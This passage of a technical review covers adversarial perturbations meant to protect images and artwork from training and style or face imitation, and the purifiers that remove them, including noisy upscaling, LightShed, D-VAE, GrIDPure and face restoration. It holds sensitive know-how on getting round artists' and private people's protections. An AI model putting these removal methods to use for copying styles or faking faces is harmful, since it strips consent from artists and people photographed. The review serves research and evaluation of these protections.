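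Dolatabadi and colleagues concluded from a theorem that imperceptible protection is impossible, because removing a larger perturbation takes more noise. The theorem limits the expected squared distance between the purified picture and the clean one when the noise level is within a certain range. But that range is empty unless the limit is at least about 5.6 per colour value, and on a scale from −1 to 1 the squared distance between two pictures can't exceed 4 per value. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about real pictures, and the case against imperceptible protection depends on the experiments.

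### Whether the purifier needs clean examples

In AVATAR's main results, the diffusion model was trained on clean versions of the pictures it purified. This is an obvious weakness, because anyone who has the clean pictures doesn't need to purify anything. To address it, Dolatabadi and colleagues first trained the diffusion model on one part of the data and made the protected pictures from another, which made no difference to the results. They then replaced the diffusion model's training data altogether. The averages below cover the same seven protections on CIFAR-10, with JPEG for comparison.

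| Purifier's training data | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100, with different classes | 79.5% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Ten ImageNet classes matched to CIFAR-10's | 75.9% | 81.5% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with targeted adversarial noise | 35.1% | 61.7% | 75.6% |
| None (JPEG compression) | 69.0% | 81.1% | 85.0% |

The purifier trained on ten ImageNet classes chosen to resemble CIFAR-10's did worse than the one trained on CIFAR-100, probably because it was a poor generator. Its FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, was 17.32, compared with 4.85 for the CIFAR-100 model. A ready-made model trained on all of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, came within 3 points of the matched purifier on each of the six protections tested. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it beat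 the matched purifier for five of the six. Having a good general image model seems to matter more than training on similar images.

The poisoned purifier represents the case closest to what a data owner would hope for, in which the exploiter has only protected pictures. It did worst, at 35.1%, against the protection in its own training data, presumably because it had learned to treat that noise as a normal part of a picture. It still recovered 60% or more against the other six protections. JPEG compression, which needs no training data, averaged 81.1%, so a shortage of clean pictures would not have stopped an exploiter in this test.

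Jiang and colleagues built a purifier that produces what they call learnable examples. It works like AVATAR but steers each rebuilding step towards the protected picture, using both the pixel-by-pixel difference and the perceptual score LPIPS. The protected picture is a good guide because it looks almost the same as the clean one. Steering keeps the result from drifting from the original, so the purifier can repeat a mild purification several times instead of applying a strong one once.

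By default they trained the diffusion model on 10,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 test pictures, a fifth as many as AVATAR used. They later tested the classifier on the same pictures, which isn't ideal even without the labels. Accuracy was 93.1% for error-minimising noise and 92.4% for coloured blocks, compared with 91.0% and 85.7% for AVATAR. On error-minimising noise, adding the steering raised accuracy from 91.9% to 93.1%, a gain that makes up more than half of the lead over AVATAR.

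Jiang and colleagues then trained the diffusion model only on house numbers and used it to purify CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Accuracy was still 89.3% for error-minimising noise and 85.6% for coloured blocks, though the images were blurrier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the same purifier was only 52.9% and 54.1%. They suspect that the steering pulls the output back towards the input's real content, but they leave the explanation open. A model trained only on digits has no information about what a frog looks like, so it must contribute something more general about how neighbouring pixels relate to each other.

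### Compression without clean pictures

Yu and colleagues did without outside pictures entirely. Their purifier is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a random code in a latent space and reconstructs the picture from it. They trained it on the protected pictures themselves, with a limit on how much information the code can carry:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,\max\big(D_{KL}(z\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)),\;k\big)$$

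The first term measures the error in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second penalises codes $z$ whose distribution differs from a standard normal distribution by more than a target $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

Such a limit suppresses shortcuts especially strongly. Yu and colleagues define $r$ as half the gap between a feature's class averages, divided by its standard deviation, and prove that the feature's divergence from a bell curve lies between $\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2$ and $\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$. In the toy example, ears have an $r$ of 1 and a divergence of at most 0.35, while the noise has an $r$ of 10 and a divergence of at least 1.6. Reproducing the noise therefore uses far more of the allowance, and leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error because it is faint. The limit would also suppress a real feature that separated the classes as sharply, but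 few real features separate them that well.

The full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that learns to predict what the compressed reconstruction leaves out, using the picture's class label. Most of the noise is in that remainder, so the method can estimate and subtract it. A second round with a looser limit then produces the final pictures.

Across eight protections on CIFAR-10, D-VAE averaged 90.01% accuracy, compared with 84.67% for AVATAR and 82.64% for JPEG. The lead over AVATAR is probably overstated, because Yu and colleagues ran AVATAR from another team's code and got lower results than Dolatabadi and colleagues had published. On the six protections that both papers tested, the published AVATAR figures average 89.2% and D-VAE's 90.1%. The clearest difference is on a protection that sets a single pixel to an extreme value in every picture of a class, a change too large for AVATAR's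 mild noise to hide. D-VAE scored 88.95% on it and AVATAR 71.62%.

Compression alone doesn't explain these results. When JPEG degraded the pictures about as much as D-VAE did, to a PSNR of around 28, models trained on them averaged only 56.42% accuracy. Plain autoencoders, which squeeze pictures through a narrow layer without the penalty on the code, also did worse than D-VAE on two of the three protections tested. When Yu and colleagues dropped D-VAE's first round, which estimates and subtracts most of the noise, its average accuracy fell to 80.52%. Accuracy stayed above 90% for four protections with faint, spread-out noise, but fell to 66.76% for coloured blocks and 51.71% for the single-pixel method.

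An exploiter does not need to know what clean pictures look like, at least against these protections. The noise works as a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the pictures' real content, and that regularity lets a purifier find it in the protected pictures. AVATAR instead relies on the noise being unusual in ordinary pictures.

When only part of a dataset is protected, an exploiter who can identify the protected pictures could leave them out, which would at least give their owners what they wanted. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on only the clean half of a dataset had an accuracy of 91.16%, and adding unlearnable examples reduced it to 69.68%. Yu and colleagues found that D-VAE could flag nearly all of the protected pictures, though it also flagged many clean ones when only a fifth of the data was protected. Purifying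 the flagged pictures instead of discarding them gave accuracies above 90%.

### Protections designed to survive purification

In *DiffUE*, Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) protect a picture by altering its encoding instead of its pixels. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which splits a picture into a list of 512 numbers describing its overall content and a second code for fine detail. They solve the same double minimisation as Huang and colleagues, but they alter the 512 numbers and let the model generate the protected picture from them. The result differs from the original in properties such as lighting and tone, which a purifier is unlikely to treat as noise.

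On CIFAR-10, three older protections failed against the purifier of Jiang and colleagues, with accuracy reaching 89% to 90% after purification, while DiffUE kept accuracy to 33.97%. Accuracy with DiffUE was 17.22% after JPEG compression and 17.11% under adversarial training. In a study, 56 photographers, artists and content creators rated the protected pictures 4.65 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.90 for the originals.

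This is the best result here for a data owner, but it shows only that one purifier failed against a protection that was new to it. Meerza and colleagues did not test AVATAR, D-VAE or an adaptive attack. D-VAE would be an informative test because it detects regularities within each class and doesn't depend on the protective change being unusual. The size of DiffUE's changes is also unclear. Meerza and colleagues aimed for at most 4/255 per colour value, but the PSNR of 32.9 they report on ImageNet corresponds to a typical change of nearly 6/255. Their PSNR figures for the older methods don't fit those methods' limits either, so the measurement may be wrong.

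Other recent work also moves the change into a latent space. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025), which protects pictures against personalised image generators, reports resistance to DiffPure across a range of noise levels. Researchers have also worked on formal guarantees. In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on keeping knowledge out of models or removing it afterwards, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) caution that these guarantees can be loose and that they cover only some of the models a training run might produce.

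### Small pictures and standard classifiers

Most of these numbers come from 32 × 32 pixel images and a ResNet-18 classifier, and results vary more on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels, AVATAR raised accuracy from 1.78% to 72.84% for error-minimising noise, but only from 13.28% to 39.79% for the robust version. Purification reduced accuracy from 74.74% to 71.08% against NTGA, which had hardly worked at that size. D-VAE reached 72.56% against robust noise on a similar set of images.

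In the most realistic test, Dolatabadi and colleagues protected the photographs of 50 of the 10,572 people in a face collection, then purified them with a diffusion model trained on a different set of faces. For three of the four protections, a recognition system trained on the collection then identified the protected people about as well as the rest. The exception was the coloured blocks, which were plainly visible on the photographs.

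All three purifiers were tested by training networks to classify pictures or extract features from them. Dolatabadi and colleagues left text-to-image generators, which learn from captions instead of a fixed list of classes, to future work.

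## Glaze, Mist and image upscaling in the protection of artists' styles

Text-to-image generators learn from captioned pictures, so they can connect an artist's name with a style. Typing a famous painter's name is often enough to copy their style, because the original training data included many works captioned with that name. To copy a less famous artist, someone usually fine-tunes the generator by continuing its training on a small set of that artist's works. The copier includes the artist's name in each work's caption and trains until the name produces the style. According to *Glaze*, as few as 20 works and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card were enough in 2023.

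Many artists find customers by showing their work online, where copiers also find it. In a survey for *Glaze*, 53% of the artists who posted their work expected to post less or take work down because of AI imitation. Protective perturbations are meant to let artists keep posting without giving copiers usable training material.

### What each tool optimises

Glaze and Mist, both from 2023, target the encoder of a latent diffusion model. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, describe such protections with a single formula:

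$$\min_\delta\; d\big(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta),\,\tau\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x+\delta,\,x)\le p$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder, $\tau$ is a target in the latent space, $d$ measures distance there, and $D$ measures how much the perturbation $\delta$ changes the picture, up to a limit $p$. The tools differ mainly in the target. Glaze uses a diffusion model to repaint the artwork in another style, and its target is the encoding of the repainted version. Both versions have the same subject and composition, so the limited perturbation is used mostly to shift features related to style rather than objects or layout. Glaze picks the other style at random from those a moderate distance from the artist's own, so that the two are clearly different. Mist uses the encoding of an unrelated picture as its target.

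Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser, the network that estimates the noise at each diffusion step. Its name comes from DreamBooth, a technique for fine-tuning a generator on a few pictures of one subject, and its developers wanted to prevent fake pictures of real people. It looks for a perturbation that makes the denoiser's errors as large as possible:

$$\max_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big\|^2$$

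The noisy code $z_t$ comes from the protected picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise in it, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of that noise. Training minimises this same error, so a copier's fine-tuning can quickly undo a perturbation computed against the original denoiser. Anti-DreamBooth therefore simulates the fine-tuning. It trains a copy of the model for a few steps, adjusts the perturbation against the updated model, and repeats.

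The Mist project also includes a version that attacks the denoiser, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes Mist that way. Hönig and colleagues tested the encoder version because they couldn't get the denoiser version to protect images reliably.

Nightshade, from the team behind Glaze, is meant to damage image generators trained on pictures without permission, a more aggressive aim than keeping an artist's style from being copied. It corrupts what a generator learns about ordinary words. In an example from Martin and colleagues, it alters pictures of dogs so that a model in training encodes them as something like cats. Many words have relatively few pictures in the training data, so even tens of altered pictures can distort what the generator produces for a word, and the damage can spread from "dog"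 to "puppy" and "wolf".

### Early tests and the dispute over IMPRESS

The Glaze team asked artists to judge the tool's results. On Stable Diffusion, at least 93% rated the protection successful, compared with less than 5% when the person copying the style had trained the model on unprotected work. The figure was still 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's works carried the perturbation. This matters to established artists because other people have already collected their older, unprotected work.

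*Glaze* also tested countermeasures. Adding noise to the protected works or compressing them heavily as JPEGs before training left Glaze's success rate above 87%, partly because the resulting imitations were poor and the artists counted poor imitations as successes for Glaze. Repairing those imitations with a denoiser or a diffusion upscaler still left the rate above 85%. The repair came after the generator had learned from the protected works, and although an upscaler can sharpen a finished imitation, it can't supply a style the generator never learned. Later removers did better at cleaning the works before training.

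One of these was IMPRESS, which Cao and colleagues published in late 2023. They noticed that a picture protected by Glaze changes more than a clean one when an encoder compresses it and a decoder rebuilds it. IMPRESS searches for a second small change that leaves the picture nearly unaltered by this process, in the hope that its encoding will then return to that of the unprotected original.

Members of the Glaze team tested the IMPRESS code and disputed its results in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu et al., 2023). They pointed out that the original tests had used painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the generator could already imitate. IMPRESS did worse on two living artists and on smooth, realistic painting, and it blurred unprotected works. They also rejected the automated score, which used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to check whether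 an imitation belonged to the right genre. CLIP would classify even a very bad cubist painting as cubist, so the score did not measure the quality of the imitation.

The criticism of the score is convincing, though it also applies to *Glaze*, which reported a CLIP score alongside the artists' ratings. The Glaze team says it stopped using such scores in October 2023. The evidence that IMPRESS fails on living artists is weaker, since it consists of example pictures without ratings. Shan and colleagues argued that people should judge imitations, but warned that ordinary online raters often lack expertise and that professional artists can be too expensive to hire.

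### Three tools, four ways round them

Hönig and colleagues designed their study with these objections in mind. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, took 18 works by each, and protected all the works with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth. Protecting every work favours the protections, because a real copier can often find some unprotected work. The Glaze team wouldn't share its code, so the researchers used the public program at its strongest setting. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set and generated pictures of ten subjects in each artist's style.

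In the baseline condition, the copier trained directly on the protected works. In the others, the copier used one of four countermeasures. Three treat the works before training and need no access to the generator's internals: adding random noise, purifying the works with DiffPure and a newer diffusion model, and "noisy upscaling", which adds noise and then applies a diffusion upscaler. The fourth, IMPRESS++, needs that access because it extends IMPRESS with changes to how the generator produces pictures.

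Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each result with an imitation trained on the unprotected works. Five workers judged each pair on image quality and on how well the style matched samples of the artist's real work. Answers in a pilot study were barely better than guesses, so Hönig and colleagues added a training session and kept only raters who got at least 80% of the control questions right.

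The table gives the percentage of votes for the imitation made from protected work over the one made from unprotected work, first for quality and then for style. A score of 50 means that raters preferred neither, so the protection had no measurable effect. A score near 0 means that the protection worked.

| Copier's method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 12 / 22 | 22 / 31 | 9 / 19 |
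| Added noise | 21 / 31 | 30 / 35 | 21 / 35 |
| IMPRESS++ | 32 / 29 | 35 / 28 | 37 / 32 |
| DiffPure | 27 / 31 | 32 / 38 | 36 / 37 |
| Noisy upscaling | 45 / 44 | 39 / 42 | 43 / 44 |
| Best of the four for each picture | 57 / 52 | 57 / 51 | 62 / 53 |

Noisy upscaling did best in every column. Averaged over the two questions, it closed more than 80% of the gap between the score with no countermeasure and a score of 50 for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and about 60% for Glaze. It worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), so the main objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to it.

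Hönig and colleagues describe their best imitations as indistinguishable, on average, from those made with unprotected work. That description is slightly too strong for noisy upscaling alone. Each score comes from 500 votes, so chance would typically move it by about 2 points, or somewhat more because the votes cluster by artist. Glaze's scores of 39 and 42 are far enough below 50 to suggest that some of the protection survived.

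The scores in the last row of the table, 51 to 62, are all above 50, but they compare the best of a copier's four attempts with a baseline that had only one. If all four countermeasures had removed the protection completely, the raters had chosen at random, and the same votes had been used both to pick the best attempt and to score it, the expected score would be about 72%. The scores therefore don't show that the protection is gone, but they do show how well a copier can do by trying all four countermeasures, which is arguably what matters to an artist.

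Results for individual artists also varied widely around the averages. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling scored 56% for the most exposed artist and 21% for the least. Hönig and colleagues found that countermeasures worked least well for artists whom the generator imitated badly even when trained on unprotected work. Artists cannot check in advance where their own work falls in that range.

### A different script was enough to weaken Glaze

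Glaze's scores in the first row, where the copier did nothing to get round the protection, are surprisingly high. In the Glaze team's study, raters judged about 4% of imitations from unprotected work to be failures and about 6% of those from protected work to be successes. An imitation from protected work should win a comparison only if it succeeds or the imitation from unprotected work fails, so it should win at most 10% of the time. In the first row, it won 22% of the votes on quality and 31% on style.

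The two studies had different raters and asked different questions, which may explain part of the gap between their results. But Hönig and colleagues also compared the fine-tuning scripts, the short programs that run the training. On one contemporary artist's work, Glaze was effective with the script its developers had used but much weaker with a standard public one. The scripts differed in software library, settings and model version. The developers' script used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the *Glaze* paper names version 2.1. It also produced worse imitations than the public script, even from unprotected work.

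Those two versions of Stable Diffusion share an encoder, so a change of encoder is unlikely to be the cause. The better training procedure probably let the model learn the style despite the shifted encodings. Nobody designed the public script to defeat Glaze, and artists cannot control which script a copier uses.

### Why noise makes an upscaler remove perturbations

An upscaler alone is a poor purifier because it roughly preserves a protective perturbation as part of the picture. Compressing the picture as a JPEG first weakens the perturbation but leaves visible artefacts. In Hönig and colleagues' tests, upscaling the compressed pictures made the artefacts worse.

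Random noise works better because the upscaler has learned to remove it. The developers of the diffusion upscaler in this study added random noise to its training pictures and gave the model the noise level, so that it would learn to produce clean results from imperfect inputs. When someone adds the same kind of noise to a protected artwork, the model can no longer rely on the fine detail in its input, so it generates most of that detail from what it has learned about ordinary pictures, which don't contain the perturbation. The larger shapes and colours remain clear enough to guide the result.

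Adding noise and upscaling are both necessary. Noise alone leaves the perturbation in the picture, as the calculation for DiffPure showed, and upscaling without noise copies it. Noisy upscaling is similar in principle to DiffPure, but an upscaler is designed to stay faithful to a degraded input while replacing its detail, which probably explains why it worked better than an ordinary image generator here.

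This also explains why robustness to one combination of tools is weak evidence of robustness to another. The Mist and Glaze teams had both reported that their protections withstood upscaling, and the Mist team had reported that its protection also withstood DiffPure, which it tested with an older, low-resolution model. Replacing JPEG compression with noise, or the older diffusion model with a newer one, was enough to change the result.

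### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues told the developers about their findings before publishing. The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 with changes meant to resist it. Hönig and colleagues had tested version 2.0 themselves on the work of one artist with a cartoon style and found no improvement over version 1.1.1. The Glaze team published sample pictures for version 2.1 covering three kinds of image, but no ratings, so it is unclear how much the update helps.

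The team's main technical objection is that noisy upscaling removes some of the art along with the perturbation. It compared the attack to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a diffusion model fill the holes. Flat, smooth styles such as cartoons lose little, while faces, textured paintings and high-contrast works lose more of what a copier wants to learn. IMPRESS, by contrast, worked worst on smooth paintings, so a style that resists one removal method may be vulnerable to another.

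Hönig and colleagues have some evidence against the objection. They applied noisy upscaling to twelve unprotected artworks by six artists and asked raters to compare the results with the originals. The raters preferred the treated version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. But twelve works are too few to rule out serious damage to particular styles. The Glaze team's first tests used its own version of the attack, and the team later acknowledged that this version produced worse images than the researchers' code.

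The raters in Hönig and colleagues' study weren't artists. The researchers had wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. A few agreed that the imitations of their own styles were successful. Hönig and colleagues argue that lay opinion matters anyway, because the people who might buy an imitation are mostly not artists. That answer is fair if the harm is lost commissions, but less adequate for the harm that the Glaze team compares to identity theft, since an artist may see at once that an imitation is wrong where a customer wouldn't. The Glaze team's own study used artists, but they came through professional networks that were working with the researchers and had a stake in the tool's success.

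### LightShed, a remover trained on the protections themselves

An upscaler can remove a perturbation even if it was never trained on perturbed pictures. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) instead trains a remover specifically on protected pictures. Anyone can obtain Glaze and Nightshade, run clean pictures through them, and collect as many before-and-after pairs as they need. *LightShed* trains an autoencoder on these pairs to reproduce only the perturbation.

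For a clean picture, LightShed's estimate of the perturbation should be almost blank. If the estimate contains enough variation, measured by its entropy, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate from it. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. When the Glaze team tested a general method for detecting unusual pictures in 2023, it found fewer than 53% of the works protected by Glaze.

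Even if Nightshade's perturbations were impossible to remove, a company that could detect them accurately could leave those pictures out of its training data, and Nightshade would do no damage. This would still keep the artist's work out of the model, which is most of what a Glaze user wants. But LightShed can also remove the perturbations, and Foerster and colleagues found that a single model could recognise several kinds of perturbation.

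The perturbations are easy to recognise because each tool produces them in a regular way. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, Foerster said that they look different from picture to picture but come from the same process. Martin and colleagues also found regular patterns, which were closely tied to each picture's content, and reported that applying two protections in sequence made detection easier. A more random perturbation might be harder to learn, but the LightShed researchers expect it would also be more visible.

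LightShed's dependence on examples is also a limitation. If a new version of Glaze produced quite different patterns, LightShed would probably need new example pairs, while an upscaler needs none. The Glaze team keeps its source code closed to make adaptive attacks harder, and this does hinder attacks that rely on the program's internals. But LightShed needs only the program's output, which a public tool can't keep secret. Pleimling and colleagues later compared both LightShed and noisy upscaling with general image editors.

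The LightShed researchers share their code only on request and for research. They say they want to warn artists and help developers build better tools. The warning concerns many people, since the University of Cambridge puts the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million.

### How far the second-mover argument goes

Hönig and colleagues draw a conclusion that goes beyond the three tools they tested, namely that adversarial perturbations can't reliably protect artists from imitation. Their argument is about who has to act first, and it can be set out in four premises:

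1. An artist chooses a perturbation before publishing and can't change it in copies that other people have already downloaded. Posting a better-protected version doesn't remove the old one from an archive or a training set.
2. A copier chooses a method afterwards, can find out which protections exist, and can try several methods before keeping the best result.
3. The protection has to withstand every method a copier might try, while a copier needs only one that works.
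4. Some method, now or in the future, will remove the perturbation and leave enough of the style to imitate.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, and a useful result follows from them alone. Let $S(m, x+\delta)$ be the quality of the imitation that method $m$ produces from a protected work, and let $M$ be the set of methods available to copiers. The protection is only as good as the copier's best option:

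$$\max_{m\in M}\;S(m,\,x+\delta)$$

With $\delta$ fixed, adding a method to $M$ can only raise this maximum or leave it unchanged. The protection on a published work can therefore only stay the same or weaken over time, and a test against today's tools cannot show with certainty how well it will work against next year's.

This doesn't establish how high the maximum will go, so the argument needs its fourth premise. A defender who has to move first doesn't always lose. Someone who publishes an encrypted file can't take it back either, but good encryption can last for decades because breaking it would require solving a very hard mathematical problem. Perturbations have no comparable protection. Encryption also hides the content from everyone without the key, whereas the style of a protected painting has to remain visible to every visitor. The perturbation exploits differences between what a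 model extracts from a picture and what a person sees, so it will probably become less effective as models come to process pictures more as people do.

The experiments support the fourth premise for the tools and artists tested. The copiers in Hönig and colleagues' study hardly needed the advantage of moving second, since their most successful methods used only techniques that predate the protections. A perturbation could still protect an artist if removing it also destroyed the brushwork that a copier wants to learn. The Glaze team says this happens with textured art, and the low scores for some artists are consistent with this, although those were often artists whom the generator imitated badly even without protection.

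Imperfect protection may still be worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful although attackers keep finding ways round them, and says that artists will protect their work again when a new version comes out. The comparison works for new pictures but not for those that someone has already downloaded, because a Glaze update can't protect existing copies the way an antivirus update protects a whole computer.

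The extra time and effort that protection demands of a copier therefore matter. Noisy upscaling took Hönig and colleagues 217 seconds per picture, or about an hour for an artist's 18 works, on top of 40 minutes of fine-tuning. That won't stop a determined copier but might deter a casual one, and the first row of the table shows that copiers who did nothing about the protection got clearly worse imitations. Removing Glaze may also carry legal risk. Shan and colleagues raise the possibility that it could fall under the US law against breaking technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, though they treat this as an open question.

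None of these studies measured how many real copiers give up when they find that a picture is protected, and the value of Glaze depends largely on that number. Hönig and colleagues warn that people who trust a protection tool too much may publish work they would otherwise have held back. The Glaze team read this as the broader claim that imperfect protection is worse than none. The risk applies to artists who post a painting only because it is protected, and no later version of the tool can undo it. Artists who would have posted the painting anyway lose only a little image quality by protecting it first.

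## Face photographs, restoration models and protection from personalised fakes

Fine-tuning on three to five photographs lets a generator make new pictures of a private person, in the same way that fine-tuning lets it copy a painter's style. People can add a protective perturbation to their photographs before posting them, as artists do with Glaze. Likeness is easier to measure than style, because a face-recognition system can compare a generated face with the real one. But faces are also easier to rebuild, because developers have trained restoration models specifically for blurred and damaged portraits.

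### How fine-tuning ties a face to a prompt

DreamBooth, the most widely used method, picks a rare string of letters that means little to the model, written here as V. It captions every photograph "a photo of V person" and trains the generator to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_V)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(\bar z_{t'},t',\bar c)\big\|^2$$

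The first term is the ordinary denoising error on the person's photographs with the caption $c_V$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the same error on pictures of other people with the plain caption $\bar c$, "a photo of a person". It preserves the model's ability to generate people in general. After training, a prompt that contains V produces fake images of the person in new scenes.

Other methods change less of the model. Textual Inversion learns only a new "word" for the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers, and leaves the image network unchanged. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights.

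Most face protections, including Anti-DreamBooth, search for a perturbation that keeps the denoising error high during fine-tuning. In *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why such a perturbation breaks the link between face and prompt. They fed protected portraits to CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and found that the perturbation made the portraits match descriptions of a person less closely and descriptions of noise more closely. Because the caption no longer fits the picture, the generator can reduce its error most easily by attaching the noise to V, the one part of the caption without an established meaning. This is a false shortcut, as in unlearnable examples, although the noise in those makes the training error small rather than large.

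Random noise of the same strength does not cause this harm, and the generated faces look far more distorted than the faintly altered training photographs. Both observations fit the explanation but don't prove it. An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence. They added a phrase for the noise to the training captions so that the model could associate the noise with that phrase and the face with V. Their identity score rose from −0.27 to 0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1, without any cleaning of the photographs. Their method also steers the finished model away from noisy pictures, so the captions may not account for the whole gain.

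How well a protection works also depends on which parts of the generator a copier trains. Zhao, Duan and colleagues compared several methods on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2023). The table gives the FID of the generated faces; a higher FID means they are further from real photographs.

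| Fine-tuning method | Unprotected photographs | Protected by Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 136 | 501 |
| DreamBooth, text encoder trained | 96 | 408 |
| DreamBooth, text encoder fixed | 149 | 215 |
| Whole image network, text encoder fixed | 155 | 158 |

In the last row, the protection barely changed FID, though a separate quality score still fell from 0.83 to 0.54. Much of the damage therefore comes from the protection's effect on the text encoder, and someone posting a photograph can't know whether whoever copies it will train that encoder.

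### GrIDPure, a purifier for full-size portraits

Zhao and colleagues wanted to adapt DiffPure for fine-tuning. The diffusion model normally used for purification handles images of 256 × 256 pixels, while Stable Diffusion needs at least 512 × 512. Noise strong enough to remove the perturbation also alters fine detail, which a generator learns even though a classifier may ignore it.

The purifier GrIDPure cuts the photograph into overlapping tiles, adds a little noise to each and denoises it. It then averages the overlaps, mixes the result with the picture it started from, and repeats the process. Because it uses several mild passes instead of one strong one, the photograph keeps its large-scale structure.

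GrIDPure was tested on CelebA-HQ portraits and on paintings. The faces were protected with either Anti-DreamBooth or AdvDM, which maximises the original model's denoising error without simulating any fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning on clean portraits, the generated faces had an FID of 120. The FID rose to 425 with AdvDM and 439 with Anti-DreamBooth, and GrIDPure lowered these to 121 and 126. At the higher of two noise levels, DiffPure lowered them to 118 and 134, but its purified pictures were much less faithful, with a PSNR of about 22 compared with almost 31 for GrIDPure.

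Simple processing was nearly as effective against AdvDM. Blurring the protected portraits gave an FID of 119, and JPEG compression gave 130. Zhao and colleagues then recomputed the perturbation to work on average across a range of such transformations, but this raised the FIDs only to 126 and 137, respectively.

They also gave the protector full knowledge of DiffPure and included the purifier in the search for a perturbation. The new perturbation was weaker on unpurified portraits, with an FID of 282 instead of 425. After purification, its FID was 133, compared with 118 for the ordinary perturbation. Knowing the purifier hardly helped, but the result may understate what a protector could do, because the search used a shortened version of the diffusion process. The history of DiffPure shows how much an adaptive attack depends on the quality of its gradients.

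More fundamentally, neither FID nor the quality score measures identity, so a purifier could have done well in these tests even if it replaced each face with a different, equally convincing one.

### Face restoration as a purifier

Liu and colleagues treated the protective perturbation as another kind of damage to repair. They passed each photograph through CodeFormer, a restoration model trained on faces, and then through a diffusion upscaler, which also cleans the hair, clothes and background.

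CodeFormer has a codebook, a fixed list of learned building blocks for faces. An encoder reads the damaged picture, a second network predicts which entry $c_k$ of the codebook belongs at each position, and a decoder draws a face from the chosen entries:

$$\hat{x}=\mathcal{D}\big(c_{k_1},c_{k_2},\dots,c_{k_n}\big)$$

The perturbation can affect this output only by changing which entries the model selects. If a slightly altered eye still leads to the same entries, the decoder produces the same eye as it would from the unaltered photograph, and the perturbation is removed. A diffusion purifier's output can vary continuously with its input, so even a small perturbation may still change the result slightly.

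The same property can make a restored face look less like the person, because a model that redraws faces from learned examples tends to replace unusual details, such as a scar or a marked asymmetry, with more common ones. CodeFormer therefore lets users trade image quality for fidelity to the input. Higher fidelity preserves more of the original picture, but probably also more of the perturbation.

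Liu and colleagues took four people from VGGFace2, a collection of photographs for face recognition, and protected four photographs of each, changing each colour value by up to 11/255. They measured identity by comparing generated and real faces using two recognition networks, and measured picture quality with two automated scores. Higher values on both measures are better for the copier. The next table shows the parts of their method separately.

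| Countermeasures | Identity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.27 | −0.43 |
| Face restoration | −0.34 | 0.02 |
| Upscaling | −0.06 | −0.44 |
| Face restoration and upscaling | −0.22 | 0.03 |
| Changed training and generation | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| All of these | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Face restoration alone made the generated pictures much better but the likeness slightly worse, as one would expect from a model that redraws faces. Upscaling had the opposite effect. Most of the improvement in likeness came from the change in training, which does not purify the images.

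The purified photographs stayed closer to their originals than other purifiers' outputs did, with an LPIPS distance of 0.27 compared with 0.43 for GrIDPure. However, LPIPS doesn't measure identity.

Across all seven protections in the study, the full method reached identity scores between 0.09 and 0.38, compared with −0.67 to −0.18 without countermeasures and −0.24 to −0.03 with GrIDPure. The full method also beat ordinary training on clean photographs, which scored −0.13, but that comparison is uneven because only the full method used the improved training. With the improved training, clean photographs scored 0.14, still lower than five of the seven sets of protected photographs. A protected photograph can't hold more information about a face than its original, so differences of this size must be largely chance, as one might expect with only four people.

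A protection that is robust to expected processing can still fail against other methods, as MetaCloak, one of the seven protections, did. It was trained against randomly chosen transformations, and JPEG compression barely changed its identity score, from −0.35 to −0.34. For Anti-DreamBooth's main version, JPEG raised the score from −0.67 to −0.21. Yet after the full method, MetaCloak had the highest identity score of the seven, 0.38.

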